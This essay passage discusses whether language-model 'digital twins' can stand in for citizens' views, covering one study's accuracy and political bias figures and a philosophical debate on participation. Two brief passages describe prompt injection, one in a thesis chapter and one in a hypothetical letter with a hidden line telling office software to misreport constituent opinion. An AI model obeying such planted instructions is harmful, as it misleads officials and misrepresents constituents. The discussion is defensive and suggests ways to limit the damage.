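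All six models also predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of people without degrees, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Suppose a district is evenly split between left and right, and the twins are right about 80 percent of people on the left but only 70 percent of those on the right. The twins would report 55 percent support for the left's position, with 40 points from people on the left and 15 from people on the right whose views they got wrong. That 5-point error is about as large as the margin of error for 400 interviews, but adding more twins wouldn't reduce it.

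The models were more useful for estimating the group's overall preferences from a few people's answers. The researchers ranked the policies by how often each won its comparisons. Choices from a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in the full group's ranking. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 others raised this to roughly 75 percent. When the researchers started with choices from a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points, so the models helped most when there was little real data. The full group was 267 volunteers, so the study didn't measure how well the method would estimate Brazilian public opinion.

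Some models also changed their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies, in some cases more than 30 percent of the time. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for use in full augmented democracy systems. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones might do better, especially if given more information about each person.

Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), doesn't settle that question. Its first chapter reprints the 2024 study, so the 77 percent it reports is the same result, and its new chapters are about groups. One builds twins of Swiss members of parliament from their legislative records and has them deliberate as a party. Another uses data from a British deliberation experiment to test how prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text for a model to follow,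 can push a model's summary of a group's views towards one side.

Prompt injection is also a risk with ordinary mail. A letter could contain a line telling the office's software to report that most constituents oppose a bill, and a poorly protected system might follow the instruction. Summarising letters in separate batches and having staff read some of them would limit the damage.

### Is a prediction a form of participation?

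In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, not only for the decisions they produce. If a model takes over those parts, their value is lost, even if the model is a perfect twin and the decision is the same. Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, though they think models could help people find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

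Even if a twin predicted exactly how the nurse would vote on the clinic bill, she would not have read the bill, argued about it with her colleagues or taken responsibility for a choice. Doing those things might also have changed her mind, in which case the twin had no fixed preference to predict.

Supporters of augmented democracy can reply that elections already ask little of people. Voters choose between bundles of policies, most of which they have never thought about, and representatives then guess what their constituents want. Gudiño and colleagues' models predicted people's preferences better than predictions based on party loyalty. But voters can remove a representative who guesses badly, while a citizen may never find out that their digital twin was wrong. Few voters have wanted to hand decisions to a machine so far. Gudiño and colleagues note that an "AI mayor" candidate in Tama City,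 near Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

Another reply is that citizens could control their twins. If the nurse had to approve every message, she would be taking part, but she would still do much of the work the twin was meant to save her. It would be more practical for the twin to pick out the three bills in fifty that she would probably care about and leave her to write about them. That would fit Lazar and Manuali's view that models can help people find information. Her comments would also count as her own participation under California's SB 1159, while a twin that commented on all fifty bills in her name might exceed ordinary human volume.

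The objection is weaker if officials use twins only as estimates, as they would a poll. Accuracy is then the main question, and checking whether twins are still accurate requires new survey answers. Twins are also worst at conveying what officials most need from letters. In Lohmann's model, the informative letters are the ones a leader could not have predicted from the writer's politics. A twin trained before the nurse's clinic shut would predict her opinion of the bill from her age, job and party, but it would have no information about the patients driving seventy miles for insulin.
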